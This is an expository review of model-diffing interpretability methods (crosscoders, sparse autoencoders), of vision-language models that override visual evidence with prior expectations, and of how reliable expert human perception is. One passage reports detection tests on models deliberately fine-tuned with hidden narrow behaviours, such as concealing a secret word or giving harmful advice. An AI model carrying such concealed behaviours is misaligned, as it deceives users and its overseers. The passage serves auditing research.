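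$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 when its chat and base directions have equal length. Researchers call features between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared", those above 0.9 "chat-only", and those below 0.1 "base-only". A feature with a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.05 scores 0.975, so it looks new in the chat model.

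A shared feature may still have changed, so *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also compares the two directions of each shared feature to separate those that training preserved from those it amplified, weakened or redirected.

### Features that only looked new

Researchers using early crosscoders found many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, and took them for concepts learned during fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of these features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, were also present in the base model. The L1 penalty used to train the crosscoders had hidden them there.

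In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. If its strength is 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ lowers each strength by 0.5, but not below zero. The crosscoder then records the concept at 2.5 for the chat model and zero for the base model. It labels the concept chat-only, although fine-tuning amplified a feature the base model already had.

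In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose the concept has strength 2 in both models. One shared feature, with a direction of length 1 for each model, adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. Two separate features add 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0), which is also 4, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature and found the multiplier $\beta$ that best fit it to the base model's activity. They then did the same for the chat model and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Suppose a concept always has strength 3 and, when the feature is active, is present 90% of the time in the chat model and 60% of the time in the base model. The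 multipliers are then 2.7 and 1.8, and the ratio is 0.67. Applying the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its leftover error shows whether shrinkage or decoupling is responsible. Shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the leftover error, while decoupling puts it in the reconstruction under another feature.

The fix was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't push the decoder directions towards zero, and it discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the pair would take up two of that fixed number instead of one. The table shows how many features each crosscoder labelled as new, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6.

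| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK still did better when Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of features. Among the 3,176 highest-ranked Gemma chat features from each crosscoder, 2,035 of BatchTopK's had low ratios, compared with 982 of the L1 version's.

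They also added features to the base model's activity and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine words or word pieces of an answer, adding the higher-ranked half of BatchTopK's features reduced the difference from the chat model's normal output by 50%, while adding the lower-ranked half reduced it by 6%. The L1 ranking did not identify the important features. Over whole answers, however, adding the activity that a crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced the difference slightly more than adding all of its features. This was true of both crosscoders, so both miss much of what chat training changes.

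Some of the surviving features have clear meanings. One is active when a user states something false, and another when a user asks about the model's own experiences. Even these may not be new detectors, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, as they would be if fine-tuning had made old detectors active in new contexts.

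### Small changes and different architectures

BatchTopK can also miss real changes. Narrow fine-tuning may greatly alter behaviour through a small change in activity, but the squared error gives weak features little weight, so stronger shared features take most of the available places.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training objective for the difference between the two models:

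$$\left\lVert (x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}})\,z_{\Delta} \right\rVert^2$$

Here the $W$s contain the decoder directions, and $z_{\Delta}$ contains the strengths of the features reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary and are the only features that can contribute to this term. To make the difference easier to find, the researchers also had each model answer ordinary prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers.

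The researchers tested the method on ten models that others had trained to have narrow habits, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving harmful advice. It found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten, while older crosscoders did so in four to six. The method also found no false differences between two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The reserved features' relative decoder lengths all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths in both copies.

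Several of the recovered directions also worked in the base model. One model had been fine-tuned to accept the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The base model rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the direction they had found, so its later layers could evidently already respond to that direction. Its earlier layers may never have produced the direction on their own, however, so fine-tuning may still have built a new detector for an existing readout.

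*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models with different architectures by dividing the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did but generally gave more false alarms. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, it found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. A standard crosscoder found only a single, broader version of the Qwen features.

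In this design, a feature's place in the Qwen section doesn't prove that Llama lacks the concept, because the crosscoder can't use that feature to reconstruct Llama's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations. They used it to transfer each feature, then had a judge model compare the effects of steering both models. More exclusive features failed to transfer with the new design than with the standard one.

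### Tracking a model with its old dictionary

Another approach is to apply an autoencoder trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one. Chopra (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* with Gemma 3 1B IT, a model that already follows instructions. Chopra trained four copies, each on one task, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Chopra then measured the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activity on 100 test examples (13 for tool use). A similarity of 1 means that the activity points in the same direction in both models.

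| Task | Raw activity, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activity hides large changes in the features, which is possible. For example, if the activity changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the raw similarity is 0.99. But if the autoencoder treats the 10 as a fixed offset and the other two numbers as features, the similarity between the features is zero.

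An autoencoder can also exaggerate a change. Those in this study set a feature to zero when its value falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a fall from 1.02 to 0.98 switches the feature off. Chopra did not compare fine-tuning with random changes of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the drop in similarity is specific to training.

Chopra's more detailed claims have weaker support. Chopra reports that training the model to refuse harmful requests disrupted 30 features in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22, and suggests that safety training acts unusually early. But the method picked the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts mean that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. By the similarity measure, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as did training on the other tasks.

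A frozen dictionary also has no entry for a new feature, which may then look like an odd mixture of old ones or be lost in the reconstruction error. Continuing to train the old autoencoder on the new model reduces this problem, and each entry's change of direction then shows how far the feature has moved. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), this approach can reveal rotations of single features that a crosscoder would average away.

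*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how the language model Llama 3.1 8B changed when developers trained it to take images. The researchers continued training the model's autoencoders on 50,000 pairs of images and questions. The updated autoencoders left 0.5% of the variance in activity unexplained at text positions and 3.7% at image positions. A dictionary learned from text evidently fits images less well, so the researchers based their comparison on the text version.

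A feature counted as "adapted" if it responded to images and its direction was among the 25% that had rotated most. About 5% of all features met both conditions. That figure doesn't measure how much training changed, because a quarter of the features would be among the most rotated even if none had moved far. The texts also changed along with the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects by training the autoencoder in stages that each change only the model or the data.

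Naghashyar and colleagues searched the adapted features for ones that became active more often for spatial questions and stayed active when a neutral request replaced the question. They then removed individual features and tested the model on the spatial relation each seemed to represent.

| Relation | Change on spatial questions | Change on general questions | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
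| Above | −15.5 points | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| On the right of | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Left of | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beside | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

This is good evidence that the model uses these features for spatial questions, although the researchers chose each feature's test questions from those that activated it most. It doesn't show that image training created the features. A model trained on text already needs to understand "the cup is above the plate", so image training may have connected an existing feature for "above" to the image input.

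### Example answers or rewards

How a model is trained may matter as much as what it is trained on. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results without showing it an answer to copy. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger model and rewarded another copy for correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics test and two tests of general knowledge.

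| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| After worked solutions | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| After rewards | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| After worked solutions | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| After rewards | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

In crosscoder comparisons, most features were shared between the models before and after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features largely specific to the new model, while reinforcement learning produced few and mostly changed the strength of shared ones. A crosscoder trained on all three versions of a model at once gave the same result, as did a comparison using Llama 3.1 8B.

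The contrast fits the test scores, but its cause is uncertain. The learning rate was 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning, so the models may differ because that model's weights changed more. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticized. The errors it causes may be more common after supervised fine-tuning, because a feature that training has strongly amplified is more likely to be mistaken for a new one. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses Shi and colleagues' measure of how specific a feature is to each model, but replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK to avoid these errors.

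Shi and colleagues also report that the most model-specific features settled early in supervised fine-tuning but kept changing during reinforcement learning. This result is harder to interpret because they trained a separate crosscoder at each stage, and they note that features with the same number in separate crosscoders may be unrelated.

To see which features improved the general scores, the researchers selected questions that the base model got wrong and the rewarded model got right. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were consistently more active in the rewarded model. Switching these features off lowered the rewarded model's accuracy on the selected questions by 14–46 percentage points, and amplifying them in the base model raised accuracy by 13–56 points. This suggests that the base models already had much of the necessary knowledge.

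However, because of how the questions were selected, the rewarded model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disruption can only lower the rewarded model's score and raise the base model's. Guessing would give about 20–25% on questions with four or five options, and some of the gains were no larger than that. Without the same test on randomly chosen features, the size of the effect is uncertain.

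### Dictionaries vary between runs

All these methods depend on a dictionary of features that can vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than those using TopK. BatchTopK is closely related to TopK, so although it avoids false differences between models, its features may be less repeatable.

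Some of this variation is harmless. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, just as a map can use north and east or northeast and southeast. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that many unstable features lie in groups of directions that reappear from run to run. They also found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next word. A claim about a new feature is therefore more convincing if the feature, or at least its group of directions, reappears in several independently trained dictionaries.

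### Telling distortion from mere change

Fine-tuning can make a feature more accurate. Suppose a feature is more active when a user states something false, and its activity has a standard deviation of 1. Before fine-tuning, its activity averages 4 for false statements and 2 for true ones, and the readout classifies a statement as false if the activity exceeds 3. The table shows two possible results of fine-tuning.

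| | Average for false statements | Average for true statements | Discriminability ($d'$) | True statements called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16% |
| Result A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Result B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 98% |

Both results could appear in a crosscoder as an amplified feature. In result A, the feature distinguishes true from false statements better than before, and moving the readout's threshold to 4.5 would remove the bias. In result B, the feature is stronger but less informative than before, and no threshold can restore the lost precision.

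To show distortion, researchers therefore need inputs whose relevant property they know without relying on either model. They can run both models on these inputs and train a new linear probe on the same layer of each. If the probe recovers the property from the old model but not the new one, and other types of readout also fail on the new model, that layer has probably lost the distinction. If both probes succeed but the new model answers wrongly, the error comes from how later layers use the information. Inputs that separate two cues, like the collages of digits and photographs, can show whether a feature has become tied to a proxy.

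A fair comparison of the spatial features would use written descriptions such as "the cup is above the plate", because the original model can't take images. If image training made the model worse at recovering the arrangement from the same sentences, it would have distorted an existing ability. Qwen2.5-7B's fall from 77.6% to 30.1% on CommonsenseQA shows that supervised fine-tuning made its answers worse, but not that the model represents the questions less accurately. If a new probe could still pick the right answers from the model's activity, much of the damage would be in how the model turns that activity into an answer.

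## When learned expectations override what was registered

Suppose a system looks at a picture of a five-legged dog and says it has four legs. Its detectors may have missed the fifth leg, or they may have registered it while a later stage answered from what dogs usually look like. Better detectors or a closer look would fix the first failure, but fixing the second requires changing the later stages.

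In a brain, expectation can merge with what the detectors register, because it may feed back into them, as it seems to in monkey V4. The two are easier to separate in a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. In one common design, an image encoder first turns the picture into a pattern of activity, and a language model then combines that pattern with the question to write an answer. The language model's expectations can't change what the encoder has already produced, although the encoder may have learned expectations of its own during training.

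### Counting an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on images of familiar things with one detail changed. They added a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a star to a flag, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered images. Across seven kinds of altered image, they averaged 17% accuracy and gave the answer that fit the unaltered version 75.7% of the time.

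| What the models counted | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2% | 94% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Parts of logos | 6% | 93% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Marks in one cell of a patterned grid | 22% | 43% |

The seventh task used optical illusions, such as the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The models averaged 78% on the classic versions but 24% on versions in which the circles or lines really differed.

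An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so the models couldn't have memorized them, yet more than half of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy by only 2 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 3. Removing the background helped far more, raising accuracy from 17% to 38% and cutting the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. A background helps a model recognize the subject but also competes with the altered detail, so the improvement is consistent with the models either failing to register the detail or registering it and letting expectations override it.

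One model, GPT-4.1, improved its accuracy at counting animals' legs from 10% to 61% when Vo and colleagues gave it labelled pictures of a normal and an altered animal, plus a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. But every altered animal in the test had exactly one extra leg, so the model could have learned to add one to the usual number without counting the legs in the picture.

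In *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in smaller open models. Asking for the position of every star on a flag raised accuracy considerably, though animals' legs remained difficult. Models trained to point at objects did much better. One of them, Moondream-2B, has only 2 billion weights but counted the altered animals' legs correctly 74% of the time. For this task, training that rewards locating each object seems to matter more than model size.

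### Reading the leg count inside a model

Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, to find out where the leg count gets lost. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained linear probes on the model's activity at three stages to distinguish four legs from five. They then repeated the test with plain pictures of four or five rectangles. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

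| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The full model | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The full model did no better than chance on animals because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg, but the language model overrides that signal with memorized knowledge.

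The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Pictures of rectangles have no usual count for a model to memorize, yet the full model scored 34 points below the probes there too. It was evidently poor at turning this activity into a number even without a conflicting expectation. A model that can't extract the count has little to use except the usual number, so answering "four" doesn't prove that it had the right count and rejected it.

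### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover the information from the activity, but the rest of the network may not be able to.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers. The first reflects the animal's general appearance and varies widely, with a standard deviation of 5. The second averages 0 for four legs and 1 for five, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe can learn to ignore the first number and classify the animal as five-legged whenever the second is above 0.5, which is right 99% of the time. If the next stage of the network adds the two numbers together, the extra leg shifts the total by 1, while the animal's appearance shifts it by about 5 in either direction. The best possible guess from that total is right only 54% of the time, so this stage can't use the leg information that the probe found.

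A probe also has the advantage of task-specific training. This one learned from 5,598 labelled examples of exactly this choice, whereas the full model had to answer a general question.

Vo and colleagues averaged the last layer's activity across positions, but a language model begins its answer from the activity at the last position in the prompt. The leg count could therefore remain readable at the positions that hold the image without reaching the position that produces the answer.

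Finally, a probe can use a shortcut. In the main benchmark, Vo and colleagues used an image generator to edit normal animals into altered ones, and they made the probe's pictures the same way. Faint traces of editing might therefore help a probe identify the five-legged animals. The rectangle pictures don't have this problem, and probes succeeded on them too, but that doesn't show that the animal probes were counting legs.

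A failed linear probe is equally inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that only a more complex classifier can decode. Researchers can tell whether a model uses the information a probe finds only by changing the model's activity, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that drawing eight answers instead of one raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 15–22 points in three models. It takes this as a sign that the models had registered the evidence but suppressed it. Chance could produce the same pattern. A model that ignored the image and gave the unusual answer 5% of the time would give it at least once in eight attempts 34% of the time. The result would be evidence of registration only if the models gave the unusual answer more often for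 altered images than for normal ones.

### Attention to the altered part

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 554 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same subject with its usual number of some part and with a different number, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Most of the numbers were small so that counting would be easy. Sixteen models chose from four possible answers with extended reasoning switched off.

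| | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Models, on average | 91.6% | 49.5% |

The human scores are majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual mistakes. If each person were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the difference between people and models is far too large for voting alone to explain.

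When models answered incorrectly about altered images, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced it a third of the time. Models gave the usual number more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the expectation.

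Alzahrani and colleagues then measured attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different positions. The model divides an image into patches, and each attention head (one of many parallel units that do this combining) gives patch $j$ the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_j$ is the patch's score and the sum runs over all positions. At the position that produces the answer, the patches showing the counted part received 35% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20% more in Gemma-3-4B. This is only a correlation. A clearly visible ear may both attract attention and be easier to count.

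To test for a causal effect, the researchers added $\log \alpha$ to the scores of those patches, which multiplies each $e^{z_j}$ by $\alpha$. If the patches had 2% of a head's attention, setting $\alpha$ to 3 would raise their share to 0.06/1.04, or 5.8%. They did this in the 5–10% of heads that already focused most on the relevant region, and for some models they also stopped those heads from attending to the rest of the image.

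| Change | Models | Gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Switching on extended reasoning | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

Increasing attention adds no information about the image, so the gain suggests that the models had evidence they weren't using. But the gain recovers less than a tenth of the 42-point drop, and it is probably inflated because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Most of the drop remains unexplained and may come from processing that this intervention doesn't affect, or from details that the encoder never registered well.

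A result in *BaseRSI* (2026) points to the encoder in at least one case. A model miscounted the legs of a three-legged bird from Vo and colleagues' collection when the legs took up only 16 image tokens, the units into which a model divides a picture. When a closer view gave the legs 280 tokens, the model answered "three" in every run. In Vo and colleagues' study, enlarging whole images raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the close-up may have helped partly by showing less of the bird.

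### Newer models

Newer models do better on these tests, but the problem hasn't disappeared. GPT-5 averaged 31% on Vo and colleagues' altered images, compared with 17% for the original five models. CounterCount tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026. Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of the normal images right, the best score of any model tested, but only 47.5% of the altered ones.

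*BaseRSI*, from November 2026, also includes results for more recent models on single images from Vo and colleagues' collection. For a wolf with five legs, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three runs, while the other commercial models answered "four" in all 18 of theirs. One image isn't enough to estimate an accuracy rate, but the results show that some recent models still make the error and that at least one can avoid it.

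Altered images are also difficult to make well. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 candidate images for a counting task were acceptable. Researchers who don't check their images carefully could therefore blame models for errors caused by ambiguous pictures.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues give a broader picture in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, answered 91% of the original questions correctly but were not tested on the variants.

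The models' average fell to 86% under a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each. Even a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each try would get all sixteen answers right only 85% of the time. But about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In only 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was given. These figures are approximate because another AI model classified the errors, although a second one gave similar figures for visual errors. The questions also weren't designed to make expectation conflict with evidence, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often models follow expectation when the two conflict.

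The effect of reasoning also suggests that many visual errors begin before the answering stage. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. Reasoning can fix a calculation error without restoring a visual detail that the model failed to register. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

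### When expectation should prevail

Relying on expectation isn't always a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the right balance between expectation and evidence. For an animal that must have either four or five legs,

$$\frac{P(\text{five} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{four} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{five})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{four})}$$

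The first fraction on the right is the expectation before looking, and the second is the strength of the evidence. The table gives the probability that the animal has five legs when a detector outputs "five".

| Share of animals with five legs | Blurred glimpse (80% reliable) | Clear look (99.9% reliable) | Two independent clear looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

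In the first row, a blurred report of a fifth leg is almost certainly wrong. Among 10,000 animals, someone who always answers "four" makes one mistake, while someone who trusts every glimpse makes about 2,000. Even trusting a single clear look would cause about 10 mistakes. Expectation should override the glimpse here because the evidence is weak and the number of legs rarely varies.

In the second row, half of the animals have five legs, as in a test made of normal and altered images. Always answering "four" would now cause 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 answers, and even the glimpse is more reliable than the old expectation. Relying on an expectation is a mistake when the world has changed or when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh it, as with the two clear looks in the first row.

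This makes it harder to judge the model that called nearly every animal four-legged. The probe on its encoder was about 95% reliable, so a reading of "five" is 19 times as likely for an animal with five legs as for one with four. But if only one animal in 10,000 has five legs, an animal that gets this reading still has only about a 0.2% chance of being five-legged. An ideal observer with the same evidence and expectation would also answer "four" every time. The observer's mistake would be to apply an everyday expectation to a test where that expectation doesn't hold.

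An ideal observer would also change its expectation after a warning. If the warning raised the expected share of five-legged animals to one in ten, the same report would make five legs 68% likely, and the observer should switch its answer to five. The warning in CounterCount raised the models' accuracy on altered images only from 49.5% to 53.8%. Either their evidence was weaker than the probe suggests, or the warning changed their expectations too little.

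The second clear look in the table helps only if it is independent of the first. Rereading the same encoded image repeats any error in the encoding. Zooming in can provide new evidence, but a model has to do it when it is needed. When Vo and colleagues let the model o4-mini crop and enlarge images, it did so on only 30% of the questions.

People rely less on expectation when they have longer to look. Vo and colleagues had 78 people count animals' legs in pictures, half of which were altered.

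| Viewing time | Correct on altered images | Usual number given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

Each viewing time had only 16–28 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The trend matches what Bayes' rule predicts for an observer whose evidence improves with time. People who looked for a fifth of a second also made many of the mistakes that the models make, but most of these mistakes disappeared with two seconds of looking.

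## How reliable trained human perception is

Almost anyone can count an animal's legs in two seconds, but reading an X-ray takes years of training. Networks that read medical images are judged against people with that training, whose reputation is a poor guide to how reliable they are. Some skills that experts struggle to explain depend largely on a simple cue, and experts who are excellent at a task can overlook a large object in plain view.

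### Learning a cue and learning its exceptions

In *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) argue that experts quickly and accurately recognize things in their field at a more specific level than novices do. For example, a birdwatcher may see a song sparrow where other people see a bird.

Chick sexing is an extreme case. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but visible differences such as the comb appear only after a month. A sexer therefore squeezes open the chick's vent and looks for a bump the size of a pinhead. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who had sexed chicks full-time for an average of 24 years. They said that at their best they sorted about 960 chicks an hour with 99.4% accuracy.

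The way hatcheries paid chick sexers makes these figures believable. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right 97.2% of the time to break even. For every thousand chicks, a sexer earned $7.84 at 99.4% accuracy but lost $8 at 95%. However, sexers could hide possible mistakes by calling ambiguous chicks male. If nobody rechecked the males, the records would overstate the sexers' accuracy.

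Chick sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*). But Biederman and Shiffrar found that a short rule captures much of the skill. They watched a man who had sexed 55 million chicks, and noticed that the bump is usually rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that also explained where to look. Beginners classified 18 photographs, read the sheet for about a minute, then classified the photographs again. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while other beginners who took the test twice without the sheet didn't improve. Professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs.

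A minute of reading doesn't make someone a professional chick sexer. The photographs came from a guide to rare and difficult types, and the professionals never misclassified the most common ones. A sexer holding a live chick can also vary the pressure to see the bump's shape more clearly.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the beginners had learned what the professionals know. After the beginners read the sheet, the correlation between how difficult they and the professionals found each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The beginners still lacked practice in handling chicks and experience of the rare types. The professionals estimated that they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, but two to six years to reach their best.

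Other skills are harder to reduce to a rule. In Marris, Perfors and colleagues' *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (2023), people without medical training learned to grade the amount of fat in a liver from 1 to 7. Ninety people practised 400 times over four sessions, seeing the correct grade after each attempt. Their average error fell by about 0.7 grades, to about 1.2, with most of the improvement in the first session. Five experts had an average error of 0.75.

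In a later experiment, 200 people practised 90 times in a single session. Some of them also saw arrows and descriptions pointing out three features the experts said they used. The group ended with an average error of 1.45, and the explanations made no measurable difference.

Explanation may have failed here because the cues don't have a fixed meaning. An expert who notices that the ultrasound's gain (amplification) was too high will interpret the rest of the image differently. Marris and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of hip fractures, where the break is always in about the same place. Beginners in that study reached about 90% accuracy after two training sessions, compared with 94% for experts.

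The experts' error of 0.75 is a limited standard because it shows how closely the experts agree, not whether they are right. Marris and colleagues had no objective measure of the fat in each liver, so they compared each expert's grade with the average of the other four. If all five graded too severely, their error would look just as low.

### What experts miss

People concentrating on one thing often fail to notice something else that is fully visible, an effect called inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on whether this happens to medical professionals.

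The most famous of these experiments is by Drew and colleagues, who asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them missed it, although more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it. But all 25 participants without medical training missed it too, so the experiment doesn't show that expertise caused the radiologists to miss it. In a separate survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and experience made little difference.

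A study of fingerprint analysts gives clearer evidence that expertise can make people miss more. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. In the final pair, one print contained either a small gorilla near the edge or a large one that covered most of the print. The large gorilla consisted of slightly thicker ridges, like those that appear when a finger presses harder.

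| | Analysts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Noticed the large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct judgements about the prints | 93% | 69% |

Robson and Tangen interpret this as skilled filtering. The thickness of the ridges varies with how hard the finger presses, so analysts learn to ignore it. They missed the gorilla even though they spent twice as long as the novices on that pair. They also never declared a match between prints from different fingers, while novices did so about a quarter of the time.

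The difference between the analysts and the novices was no longer statistically significant when Robson and Tangen counted people as noticing the large gorilla only if they mentioned it before being asked about it. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average, and inattentional blindness can increase with age. But age should also have made them worse at noticing the small gorilla, and they noticed it slightly more often than the novices did.

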